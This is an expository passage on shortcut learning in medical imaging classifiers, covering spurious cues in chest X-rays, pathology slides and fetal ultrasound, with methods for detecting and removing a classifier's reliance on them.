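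In early COVID-19 research, many groups took all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained classifiers in the same way to see what they would learn. Their first dataset combined 112,120 negative images from one American hospital with a collection of 408 images, most cropped from figures in scientific papers. The second, which was meant to be fairer, had 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive images, all from the Valencia region of Spain, although from different periods and only partly from the same hospitals.

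DeGrave and colleagues tested each classifier on held-out images from its own dataset and on images from the other dataset. The table gives the AUROCs from their preprint.

| Training data | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| American archive and published figures | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Two Spanish collections | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Since guessing scores 0.5, the first classifier lost about half its advantage over chance. Taking all the images from one region did not help. One reason may be the direction of the X-ray beam. Staff usually X-ray patients from behind, but often do it from the front if the patient is too ill to go to the X-ray room. The heart looks larger in images taken from the front. In the Spanish data, 58.1% of the COVID-19-positive images and 4.7% of the negative ones were taken from the front. By the formula in the previous section, a rule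 that used only the beam's direction would reach an AUROC of (1 + 0.581 − 0.047) / 2 = 0.77.

DeGrave and colleagues also considered less troubling explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better on the other dataset, so excessive complexity was not the cause. Performance also still dropped when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so the disease might have been less obvious in those images than in the published figures.

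The researchers first used heatmaps to find out which cues the classifiers used. These highlighted the lungs in some images, but also side markers, arrows, image edges and the patient's shoulders. The researchers then trained a different kind of network to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative. This network changed the brightness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also the markers and the borders. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the new class, so the changes must have included most of the cues the classifiers relied on.

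Neither result isolates the effect of a marker, so the researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image. They measured the change in *log odds*, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability of COVID-19. In the negative image, the log odds rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising the probability from about one in a million to almost 50%. In the positive image, they fell from 10.00 to 4.37, but the probability only fell from over 99.99% to about 98.8%, so counting flipped diagnoses would have missed this effect.

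As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score more than the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised its score by about 6.5. Swapping patches is easier than the inpainting checks for skin images because it doesn't need a second network to paint a plausible background.

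Testing a classifier at another hospital can fail to reveal a shortcut if the cue exists there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise the patient's sex and the beam direction in both datasets. If men have COVID-19 more often in both places, or if both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients from the front, a classifier that uses these cues will do well at both. The 0.76 may therefore still overstate how well the first classifier recognised the disease itself. In an interview for the Physics World article *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers recommended that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images.

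### Testing for contrast and sharpness

Cropping an X-ray to the lungs removes the markers and borders but not differences in contrast. These are harder to separate from disease, because disease also changes a lung's contrast. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that finds such differences in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic classifier on it.

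Researchers took 46,894 X-rays in which radiologists had found nothing abnormal and randomly split them into two halves. They changed the contrast of one half and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Since no image showed disease, the network could only learn the contrast. They trained another network the same way on sharpness, and called both networks "shortcut detectives".

Before using a detective, the researchers checked that it did not react to COVID-19. They ran it on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group, where positive and negative images had been collected at the same hospitals during the same months. A detective that ignored the disease should not have been able to separate the two groups, and the AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.56, near the 0.5 expected by chance. When the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of only the positive images, the AUROC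 rose to 1.00. When they altered only the negative images, it fell to 0.00, which is also perfect separation but with the two groups ranked in reverse.

Then they applied the detectives to four other COVID-19 datasets:

| Dataset | Sharpness detective | Contrast detective |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx (public, from many sources) | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV (Valencia region) | 0.47 | 0.56 |
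| MIDRC (several American institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 |

A classifier trained on COVIDx had an AUROC of 1.00 on COVIDx test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three datasets. One trained on the Henry Ford images generalised much better despite a lower internal score, with 0.78 on Henry Ford test images and 0.75 to 0.79 on the other datasets. Contrast and sharpness may not have caused the whole drop for the COVIDx classifier, because COVIDx may contain other cues, such as markers, that the detectives were not trained to find.

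DeGrave and colleagues also took their positive Spanish images from BIMCV, but paired them with negative images from a separate, older archive. Zhang and colleagues took both positive and negative images from BIMCV. An assessor should therefore test the combination of collections that the developer used, because testing the positive collection alone would not show how it differs from the negatives.

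Contrast separated 943 computer-generated X-rays from 1,000 real ones with an AUROC of 0.05, where 0.5 is chance. The generated images looked realistic to people, but a developer who used them to add images of a rare disease could make contrast a new cue for that disease.

A more routine first step is to list the hospital, machine and beam direction for every image and count how often each occurs with each diagnosis. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes AutoQC, a free program that produces this kind of overview for large collections and flags images to inspect by hand.

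### Patient characteristics that people cannot see

Radiologists cannot see some cues in X-rays even when they look for them. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, networks recognised patients' recorded race from chest X-rays. Body-mass index (weight relative to height) does not explain this. A model given only that index had an AUROC of 0.55, while the image models scored 0.92 to 0.99 within groups of patients with a similar index.

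The way hospitals take X-rays may partly explain why AI can recognise a patient's race from them. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links this ability to the X-ray settings and reports that mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines underdiagnosis as wrongly declaring a patient healthy, which can leave a sick person without treatment. It becomes a bias when it affects one group more than another. For example, if one group is X-rayed more often on a particular type of machine, a classifier could associate that machine's contrast with the group's rate of disease. An assessor can test for this by varying the contrast or exposure of the test images within the range of real machines and comparing the number of missed diagnoses in each group.

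As with ink in skin photographs, a network's ability to recognise race or sex does not show that a diagnostic classifier uses that information. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* illustrates this with CheXpert X-rays and *pleural effusion*, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The researchers trained one classifier on images in which nearly all patients with an effusion were women and those without one were men, and another on equal numbers of each combination of sex and diagnosis. A simple model could predict the patient's sex from the first classifier's features with an AUROC of 0.924, and from the second's with 0.909. Yet only the first classifier failed badly on the combinations that were rare in its training data, such as men with an effusion.

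The same study introduces OSCAR, a method for testing whether a classifier uses such a characteristic and where in the image it finds it. OSCAR requires a label for the suspected characteristic, but nobody has to know what it looks like. It works as follows:

1. Train three networks. The *test model* is the classifier under examination. The *baseline model* makes the same diagnosis but learns from data balanced by sex. The *attribute model* predicts sex.
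2. Make a heatmap for each network and each test image.
3. Divide every image into the same regions, such as the squares of a grid, and rank the regions by their average importance in the heatmap.
4. For each network, take the median rank of each region over all test images. This gives one list of ranks per network.
5. Test whether the lists of the test model and the attribute model agree more than the baseline model can explain.
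6. Map the regions that contribute most to the agreement.

Step 5 matters because two networks may both concentrate on the lungs without sharing a shortcut. OSCAR first predicts the test model's ranks from the baseline model's ranks with a straight-line fit, and subtracts the prediction. It does the same for the attribute model. It then calculates the correlation between the remainders, called the *partial correlation*:

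ρ = corr(*e*<sub>test</sub>, *e*<sub>attribute</sub>)

If the baseline model ranks a region near the armpit as unimportant but both other networks rank it highly, both remainders have the same sign and the region raises the correlation.

For the heavily imbalanced X-ray classifiers, the partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 with one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 with another. It fell towards zero as the researchers added more of the rare combinations to the training data, which should happen if it measures reliance on sex. A similar experiment with brain scans and Alzheimer's disease gave 0.89. The researchers created much stronger imbalances than most real datasets would contain, so these values show that OSCAR can detect a severe shortcut, but not how often such shortcuts occur.

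The X-ray maps did not highlight one small region, which the researchers suggest may be because the shadow of breast tissue spreads across much of the image. This also made the maps less useful for correcting the problem. Reducing the weight of the suspicious regions raised accuracy for the worst-affected group from 25.9% to 30.3% with one design but lowered it from 34.6% to 33.4% with the other. In photographs of faces, where the cues for sex were more concentrated, the same procedure raised accuracy for the worst-affected group from 20.8% to 74.8% with the first design.

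OSCAR could test for brightness if an investigator labelled the images by machine or by exposure, but its published experiments concern only sex. Brightness affects every region, so the map would probably be diffuse and less useful than the correlation. The method also depends on the quality of the heatmaps and requires aligned images, where a given square covers roughly the same anatomy in every patient.

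### Stain as the signature of a laboratory

Pathologists usually stain tissue with hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most of the surrounding material pink. The balance between the two colours depends on the dye recipe and how long the tissue stays in each dye. Frozen tissue also looks different from tissue preserved in formalin, and scanners differ in calibration, resolution and file compression. A laboratory that follows the same routine will therefore produce slides with a recognisable appearance.

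*Multi-Channel Auto-Encoders and a Novel Dataset for Learning Domain Invariant Representations* (2021) describes three collections of bowel tissue that differed in colour even though all three used the same dyes and magnification. One was largely dark purples and reds, another bright pinks and bluish purples.

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to identify which hospital had supplied a slide in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), an archive of more than 20,000 slides widely used to train and test classifiers. For each of six cancers, they calculated the AUROC for separating one hospital's slides from all the others and averaged it over the hospitals. The averages ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. A model given only clinical information, such as the patient's age and cancer stage, averaged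 0.623, so differences between the patients explain little of the networks' success.

Colour was one of the differences between the hospitals' slides. When the researchers arranged the breast cancer slides by the network's features, they saw a gradient from slides dominated by hematoxylin to slides dominated by eosin. The hospitals were still recognisable after *stain normalisation*, which adjusts slides to a common colour scale, with an average AUROC above 0.85 for every method and cancer. Normalisation made the overall colours more alike, but differences in texture, meaning the pattern of light and dark among neighbouring pixels, persisted.

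Converting the slides to grey did not solve the problem either. In a simulation, Howard and colleagues added an artificial staining fault to some slides from a single hospital. A network identified the faulty slides perfectly, and it still had an AUROC of 0.934 after greyscale normalisation. A darker stain produces darker pixels even in greyscale, so a greyscale test cannot rule out a stain shortcut.

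Recognising which hospital a slide came from helps a classifier only if the label it must predict is more common at some hospitals than at others. Hospitals in TCGA often differ in this way. For example, among those that supplied at least 20 breast cancer slides, only two supplied slides mostly from patients whose disease got worse within three years. A network could use the appearance of those two hospitals' slides to predict a poor outcome.

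To see how much this inflated test scores, the researchers trained classifiers for 58 outcomes and patient characteristics and tested them with two kinds of cross-validation. Standard cross-validation divides the slides into three parts, trains on two and tests on the third, then rotates the parts, so slides from one hospital can end up in both the training and the test data. *Preserved-site cross-validation* keeps all the slides from each hospital in one part. Allocating hospitals at random could leave one part with hardly any positive cases, so an optimisation program chooses the allocation that makes the proportions of positive cases as equal as possible across the parts.

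When each hospital's slides were kept together, the AUROC fell by 0.069 on average and by as much as 0.291. Of the 56 characteristics predictable under the standard method, 51 had lower scores and 20 were no longer predictable at a statistically significant level. Some of the decline may occur because unfamiliar stains make real signs of disease harder to recognise, so the average drop does not directly measure reliance on shortcuts. The lower score is still the relevant one for someone assessing a product for use in new hospitals.

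Networks can also pick up a laboratory's signature without being trained to look for it. In *Biased data, biased AI*, researchers passed 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions through two existing networks and used the resulting features to predict which institution each slide came from. The predictions were right 70% of the time with a network trained on everyday photographs, and more than 86% of the time with KimiaNet, which has the same design but was trained to recognise types of cancer in TCGA. Training on cancer evidently did not remove the signature. But the increase doesn't prove that KimiaNet used the stain to recognise cancer, because institutions that supplied only certain cancers would also be easier to identify from the tumour itself.

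Neither network is one of the large pathology foundation models that developers now start from, so the percentages can't be used as estimates for those models. A developer can run the same test on a foundation model by extracting features from slides of one cancer, training a simple classifier to predict the laboratory from them, and testing it on new patients. If the classifier predicts the laboratory easily, the next step is to check whether diagnosis is less accurate on slides from laboratories withheld from training.

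A researcher can run an even simpler test for colour by reducing each image to its average red, green and blue values and fitting a small model to predict the tissue type from these three numbers. A histogram of all the colours in the image would give the model slightly more information. Neither the averages nor the histogram contains the shapes or positions of cells, so a high score shows how well colour alone can predict the tissue type.

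NCT-CRC-HE-100K, a popular collection of bowel tissue, is well suited to this *colour-only baseline*. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) describes it as 100,000 small image patches from 86 slides, in nine classes including tumour and several kinds of non-tumour tissue. If the classes were equally large, guessing would be right 11% of the time. A much higher score from colour alone would mean that high accuracy on this collection is weak evidence that a network recognises cell structure. It would not by itself make colour a spurious cue, because fat, muscle and tumour take up the dyes differently.

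Slides have more than 1,000 patches each on average, so a random split would put patches from the same slide in both training and test data. The split should keep all patches from the same slide, and preferably the same patient, together. The collection exists with and without stain normalisation, and running the baseline on both versions would show how much colour information remains after normalisation.

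### Yellow text on fetal ultrasound

In ultrasound, the cue may be something the clinician added. During late pregnancy, sonographers measure the fetus on *standard planes*, agreed cross-sections of the head, abdomen and thigh bone. They place measuring marks called *calipers* on the image and often add a text label. These overlays become part of the saved image.

Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, trained a network to sort fetal ultrasound images into head, abdomen, thigh bone and other. All 2,830 training images had overlays, so counting the overlays in each class would have shown no imbalance. The cue was the overlays' content, because a text label can name the plane and the arrangement of the calipers depends on what the clinician is measuring. A count therefore has to record each overlay's text and shape as well as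 its presence.

The network correctly classified 97.0% of new images with overlays but only 85.6% of those without. Some of the difference could be due to image quality, which was lower in the images without overlays because clinicians measure on their best pictures. To separate the effect of the overlays from that of image quality, the researchers removed the overlays before training and tested on the same images again.

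The overlays on the anatomy were always yellow, so a program selected the yellow pixels, widened the selection slightly and filled it in using one of several methods. The table compares two of these filling methods with leaving the overlays in place. The accuracies are averages over ten training runs.

| Treatment of the overlays | Images with overlays | Images without overlays | Images from another country, without overlays |
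|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 85.6% | 80.5% |
| Black boxes | 96.3% | 91.7% | 79.2% |
| Gaps filled from neighbouring pixels (interpolation) | 96.1% | 93.7% | 80.3% |

Filling the gaps reduced the 11-percentage-point difference between images with and without overlays by about 8 points. The overlays must therefore have caused most of the difference, and picture quality could plausibly explain the rest. Black boxes helped less, possibly because their position and size still showed where the calipers had been. Two neural networks trained to erase the overlays did no better than the simple methods.

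None of the methods improved accuracy on the foreign images. That test set included scans from earlier in pregnancy and a different mix of "other" images, which could have made it harder to classify regardless of overlays. When Mikolaj and colleagues included some images without overlays in the training data, accuracy on the foreign images was 84.7% without overlay removal and between 80.9% and 83.1% with it. Not all of these reductions were statistically significant, but they are a reason to test each correction on outside data.

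The classifier may have used the shape of the overlays rather than their colour, as with the charts beside skin lesions. Testing it on images with the overlays turned grey would show whether it relied on colour.

### Which checks carry over

Of these checks, hiding the region of interest needs the most adaptation to each image type. In a chest X-ray, an assessor can cover the lungs and heart and train a network on the markers, shoulders and borders that remain. On a tissue slide, the tissue fills the picture, so the assessor uses a colour-only baseline instead. In ultrasound, the overlay lies on the anatomy, so it works better to keep only the overlay on a black background and test how well a network can predict the plane from it.

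| Check | Chest X-rays | Tissue slides | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count by label | Hospital, machine, beam direction and marker style | Laboratory, scanner and average colour | Text, caliper shape and scanner |
| Measure what the cue predicts alone | Cover the lungs and heart | Use average colours or a colour histogram | Keep only the overlay |
| Edit the test images | Swap markers; vary contrast within the range of real machines | Vary the stain within the range of real laboratories | Erase or recolour the overlay |
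| Withhold a source from training | Whole hospitals | Whole laboratories | Whole clinics or countries |
| Locate a hidden cue with OSCAR | Suitable if the chests line up | Unsuitable for ordinary patches, which show no fixed anatomy | Suitable only for views that can be aligned |

Changing the contrast or stain also changes how diseased tissue looks, so an assessor needs a comparison classifier trained on data in which every hospital supplied both sick and healthy patients. If the same edit changes far more diagnoses in the classifier under test than in the comparison classifier, loss of medical detail is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

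## Removing a classifier's reliance on colour cues

A developer whose classifier relies on a colour cue can change the training images, process their colours, change the way the network learns, or edit the trained network. Most of these corrections require information about the cue, from one label per image to an exact outline of the artefact.

A correction may be worthwhile even if it leaves the average score unchanged, because the average mostly reflects images in which the cue points to the right diagnosis. A more informative measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any group when test images are grouped by diagnosis and cue. For colour charts, the most important group to check is malignant lesions with a chart. Nauta and colleagues had no such images in their ISIC data, so they had to create them by pasting charts into images of malignant lesions.

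### Changing the images

Cropping is the simplest correction. When Winkler and colleagues cropped surgical ink out of their photographs, most of the false alarms disappeared. However, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei point out in *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) that cropping is slow and expensive because an experienced dermatologist has to do it to avoid losing important skin. Cropping also cannot remove an artefact that lies on the lesion.

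In *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022) automated the process with NoiseCrop, which replaces everything outside a rough outline of the lesion with random coloured noise, then enlarges the lesion to fill the frame. They applied it only to test images, so the network needed no retraining. On a trap set of the kind described earlier, NoiseCrop raised an ordinary network's AUROC from 0.58 to over 0.72. The network had evidently learned useful features of the lesions but had relied more on the artefacts.

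Networks trained to resist artefacts did worse with NoiseCrop than without it on three of four outside collections. The noise itself may have disturbed the networks, although it had not done so on the trap set. Bissoto and colleagues think it more likely that the surroundings contained other spurious cues that still helped in those collections.

A developer can also leave out every training image that contains the cue. This takes no extra computing, but for charts it discards nearly half of the benign images. In *Interpretations are useful*, removing these images raised the AUROC on test images without charts only from 0.87 to 0.88. The F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, rose from 0.56 to 0.59.

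Inpainting keeps these images. Nauta and colleagues used it to test their classifier, and also painted the charts out of the training images and trained the same type of network again. The table shows the share of correct diagnoses in each group.

| Test images | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with a chart | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign, no chart | 53.7% | 58.6% |
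| Malignant, no chart | 90.2% | 86.8% |
| Malignant, chart pasted in | 19.1% | 51.2% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 19.1% to 51.2%, but the retrained classifier still missed almost half of the malignant lesions with a chart. As the earlier tests suggested, a classifier that has never seen a chart can perform poorly on images that contain one. The retrained classifier also missed about 17 more of the 492 malignant lesions without a chart. Because it also correctly classified more benign lesions, a lower threshold might catch some of the missed malignant ones.

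The method requires an outline of every chart and a second network to fill in the outlined areas. It may also create a new cue, because only benign training images contained inpainted areas and the classifier could have learned to associate traces of inpainting with benign lesions. Nauta and colleagues saw little evidence of this, but their results don't rule it out. When they inpainted random ovals in test images without charts, the original classifier's sensitivity fell by 3.2 percentage points and the retrained classifier's by 7.5. They suggest adding randomly inpainted images to the training data if the problem arises. These should include both benign and malignant lesions, so that the traces don't indicate the diagnosis.

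### Correcting the colours

A tint has no outline to cut or paint over. *Colour constancy* methods instead estimate the colour of the light and adjust the whole image as if the light had been white. One common method, Shades of Gray, assumes that a suitable average of all the pixels should be grey. For each colour channel *c* (red, green or blue), it calculates

*e<sub>c</sub>* = ( (1/*N*) Σ *I<sub>c</sub>*(*i*)<sup>*p*</sup> )<sup>1/*p*</sup>

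where *I<sub>c</sub>*(*i*) is the value of pixel *i* and *N* is the number of pixels. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. A higher *p* gives bright pixels more weight, and 6 is a common choice. Two pixels with red values of 100 and 200, for example, have an ordinary average of 150 but give 179 with *p* = 6. The method then multiplies each channel by *g*/*e<sub>c</sub>*, where *g* = √((*e<sub>R</sub>*² + *e<sub>G</sub>*² + *e<sub>B</sub>*²)/3) keeps the overall brightness similar.

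If a photograph is almost entirely skin with red, green and blue values of (200, 160, 120), the three estimates are also 200, 160 and 120, and *g* is 163.3. The method multiplies red by 0.82, green by 1.02 and blue by 1.36. A brown lesion pixel of (150, 100, 60) becomes (122, 102, 82), which is less yellow.

The skin in this example becomes (163, 163, 163), a neutral grey. The method removes the warm colour whether it came from the lamp or the skin, so it could weaken a real difference between inflamed and pale skin.

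A chart also affects the estimate. If a blue chart of (60, 100, 220) covers a tenth of the same photograph, the estimate for blue rises from 120 to 155, and the corrected lesion pixel changes from (122, 102, 82) to (130, 109, 66). The correction can therefore spread information about the chart across the whole image, where it remains even if someone later crops the chart out. Developers should leave charts and ink out of the calculation.

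*Colour jitter* makes the training images more varied in colour instead of more uniform. The developer randomly changes the hue, saturation or brightness of each image, so that a particular tint no longer predicts the label. This requires no labels and little computing, but it can only reduce reliance on tints within the range of the random changes. It also does little about cues with a recognisable shape. In a 2020 study, Bissoto and colleagues varied the hue of every image by up to 20%, and their networks still failed on a trap set built from artefacts such as rulers and dark corners. Jitter can also change how an anomaly detector responds to colour, as a later section explains.

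Converting an image to greyscale removes hue but preserves other cues, such as the shape of an oval chart or the darkness of a stain. It also destroys medical evidence by giving different colours the same grey value. Under a common formula, 0.299*R* + 0.587*G* + 0.114*B*, a brown of (130, 90, 60) and a blue-grey of (80, 100, 140) both become 99, although dermatologists count them as different colours when they assess a lesion.

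Colour constancy and jitter can also remove colour that the diagnosis needs, though to a lesser degree. To measure this loss, the developer can train one classifier with the correction and one without it, then test both on images that lack the spurious cue. A lower score for the classifier trained with the correction suggests that the correction has removed useful colour.

### Penalising the use of a chart

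The remaining methods leave the images as they are and change what the network learns from them. *Interpretations are useful* introduced contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), which penalises a network during training if the chart contributes to its prediction.

CDEP first splits the calculation in the network into two parts. One part, β, follows the contribution of the chart's pixels through every layer, and the other contains everything else. The two parts add up to the network's usual output. If a score of 3.0 for "benign" consists of 1.2 from the chart and 1.8 from the rest of the image, training should push the 1.2 towards zero. The loss, the quantity that training minimises, is

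loss = prediction error + λ Σ | β(*S*) − *t*(*S*) |

where *S* is an outlined region, *t*(*S*) is the contribution it ought to make (zero for a chart), and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A program located the charts by dividing each image into patches of similar colour and selecting those that differed clearly from a typical Caucasian skin tone. This saved the researchers from outlining the charts by hand, but such a rule needs checking on darker skin.

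On images without charts, CDEP achieved an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.87 for ordinary training and 0.88 for training that excluded the charted images. The corresponding F1 scores were 0.61, 0.56 and 0.59, so excluding those images achieved about half of the improvement. Neither test set contained a malignant lesion with a chart, so these scores do not show whether CDEP prevents the dangerous error that Nauta and colleagues found.

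An older method, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), penalises the network if a small change to the chart's pixels would alter the prediction. It reduced the AUROC to 0.75. The comparison may be unfair to RRR, because it needs much more memory than ordinary training, while CDEP needs only a little more. The researchers therefore had to train RRR on small batches and could not search widely for good settings.

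CDEP can also work without an outline. When applied to handwritten digits whose colour was a misleading signal, it penalised the contribution of individual pixels, so the network had to use combinations of pixels, such as shapes. In skin photographs, this penalty could also discourage the network from using the lesion's own colours.

### Unlearning ink, rulers and cameras

*Adversarial unlearning* is a method for removing information about an artefact from a network's features. It requires a label for whether each image contains the artefact, but not for where the artefact is. Two small classifiers receive the same features, one to predict the diagnosis and the other to predict the artefact. Training improves both classifiers but changes the shared features so that the artefact becomes harder to predict.

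Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei compared two versions. In Learning Not to Learn, the features are trained to minimise

loss = diagnosis error − μ × artefact error − λ × uncertainty about the artefact.

The minus signs mean that training changes the features so that the artefact classifier makes more errors and becomes less certain. In practice, a *gradient reversal layer* flips the sign of the artefact classifier's gradient before it reaches the shared features.

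Turning a Blind Eye trains the artefact classifier in one step and the features in the next. It adds a *confusion loss*, −Σ (1/*n*) log *p<sub>k</sub>*, where *n* is the number of possible answers and *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability of answer *k*. For the question "ink or no ink?", probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give the lowest loss, 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.20. Minimising this loss therefore trains the features to push the artefact classifier towards a pure guess. The researchers also tested a hybrid of the confusion loss and gradient reversal.

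The researchers used 35,574 ISIC images. A program found ink by its colour and people checked the results, but all the rulers had to be labelled by hand. To make ink or rulers a strong shortcut, the researchers removed benign images with that artefact and added many altered copies of malignant images that contained it. They then tested the networks on the 130 lesions from Winkler and colleagues' ink study, with and without ink. For the ruler test, they digitally added rulers to the unmarked photographs. The table gives mean AUROCs over six training runs.

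| Method | Ink experiment: unmarked | Ink experiment: with ink | Ruler experiment: unmarked | Ruler experiment: with ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Hybrid | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

All three methods reduced the harm without eliminating it. The hybrid did best against rulers and was close to the best against ink. But the test set contains only 23 melanomas. A developer would also need the false-alarm rate at the threshold the clinic will use, which the AUROC does not measure.

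The same method can target a cue that affects the whole image, provided there is a label for its source. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used the dimensions of each ISIC image as a proxy for the instrument that took it, and trained networks to unlearn the instrument. With the ResNeXt-101 network, Turning a Blind Eye raised the AUROC on the Asan test set, a collection of 852 clinical photographs, from 0.768 to 0.857. It also raised the score on three of the other four test sets and barely changed it on the last. With ResNet-101, it lowered the score on all five, so a developer can't assume that a correction that helps one network will help another. A later section discusses attempts to make networks unlearn skin tone.

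### Training on the hardest combination

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all images, so a small group hardly affects the result. Suppose 900 benign lesions without a ruler have an average error of 0.1 and 100 benign lesions with a ruler have an average error of 0.9. The overall average is 0.18, which looks acceptable. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (GroupDRO) minimises the error of the worst group instead:

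loss = max over groups *e* of (average error in group *e*)

In this example, training would concentrate on the 0.9.

Bissoto and colleagues defined the groups by the same seven artefacts that the laboratory had recorded in 2020. Each artefact can be present or absent, which gives 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 combinations, or 256 when divided into benign and malignant. More than 90 of these groups occurred in the training data. The researchers annotated the 2019 ISIC images with seven networks trained on a smaller collection in which people had labelled the artefacts, so some of the labels used in the procedure were incorrect.

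On the most strongly biased trap set, the AUROC was 0.58 with ordinary training, 0.68 with GroupDRO, and 0.74 with GroupDRO and NoiseCrop together. When the trap was weak, GroupDRO did worse than ordinary training. This doesn't necessarily count against GroupDRO, because relying on a cue improves the score when the cue is associated with the same label in the test set as in training.

The outside collections are a better check. Without NoiseCrop, GroupDRO improved results on PH2, a set of 200 dermoscopic images, at every level of training bias. On Derm7pt, it helped with the clinical photographs only when training bias was high, and it did not help with the dermoscopic images. The full procedure, with NoiseCrop, was consistently better only on PAD-UFES-20, a set of smartphone photographs. PH2 contains dark corners and PAD-UFES-20 contains ink, and both artefacts occur in the ISIC training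 images. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to ignore the artefacts present in training, without necessarily relying more on medical evidence.

### Rebalancing and separating features

Because GroupDRO and unlearning are complicated, a developer should compare them with a simpler method such as *rebalancing*, which shows the network rare combinations of diagnosis and cue more often. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, a benchmark from February 2026, made this comparison on two medical datasets.

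In the first dataset, networks had to recognise pleural effusion in CheXpert X-rays, and the cue was the patient's sex. In the second, they had to recognise drusen, small deposits under the retina, in optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, and the cue was an artificial filter that removed a narrow band of fine detail. In both training sets, the cue matched the diagnosis in 95% of images. In the reversed test set, 95% of images had the combinations of cue and diagnosis that were rare in training, so the score on it is close to a worst-group score.

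The benchmark tested several forms of *feature disentanglement*. A network divides its features into two halves, one for the diagnosis and one for the cue, and the loss includes a penalty if one half reveals information about the other:

loss = classification error + λ × dependence between the halves

Distance correlation can measure dependence between the halves, and is zero only if they are independent. Mutual information can also measure it, but a separate network has to estimate the value. The table also includes adversarial unlearning.

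| Method | X-rays, ordinary test | X-rays, reversed test | OCT, reversed test | Training time, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 minutes |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 minutes |
| Adversarial unlearning | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 minutes |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 minutes |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 minutes |
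| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 minutes |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone did almost as well as the best method and took the least time. On the OCT scans, adding distance correlation seemed to help, although the scores for rebalancing varied considerably between training runs. Another method, which penalised differences between the statistical distributions of the two halves, scored only 0.49 on the reversed X-rays. This is unsurprising, because two identical halves would have the same distribution even though each could be predicted exactly from the other.

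Rebalancing alone did not remove the cue from the features. A simple classifier could still identify the patient's sex from the diagnosis half of the features for 67% of the X-rays, compared with 54% when rebalancing was combined with distance correlation (chance is 50%). Diagnoses were almost equally good with both methods, which fits the earlier finding that a network can retain information about sex without relying on it.

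Neither cue was a colour. The OCT filter comes closest to a scanner's effect on the whole image, but it was artificial and never varied. The 95% match was also very high. On the OCT scans, the corrections made a clear difference only when the match reached about 90%, though some helped on the X-rays at 70% to 85%.

Rebalancing also does not help if the training set has no images of malignant lesions with charts, because there are none to repeat. GroupDRO has the same problem, because it cannot reduce the error on an empty group. The developer has to collect such images or create them, for instance by pasting charts beside malignant lesions in the training set. Nauta and colleagues pasted charts only into test images, so their results do not show how well this would work.

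### Finding a cue and editing the network

All the corrections so far assume that someone has already identified and labelled the cue. Reveal2Revise is a framework for cases where nobody has. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, extended it so that much of the labelling is automatic. The procedure has five steps:

1. Group images for which the network reached its prediction in a similar way, or group parts of the network that respond alike. A person inspects unusual groups and decides whether they represent a spurious cue.
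2. Collect the network's features for some images with the cue and some without it, and find the direction in feature space that separates them.
3. Score all the other images along this direction. People check those with high scores, correct the labels, and repeat the previous step.
4. Retrain the network with a penalty for using this direction, or remove the direction from its features.
5. Test the network again on images with and without the cue.

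As a simplified example, suppose a network has only two features, the cue has the direction *h* = (0.6, 0.8) and an image has the features *a* = (2, 1). The image's score for the cue is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 × *h* from the features removes the cue, leaving (0.8, −0.6), whose score is zero. The network needs no retraining, but if a sign of disease lies partly in the same direction, the subtraction removes some of that too. One variant limits this damage by editing only images in which it detects the cue.

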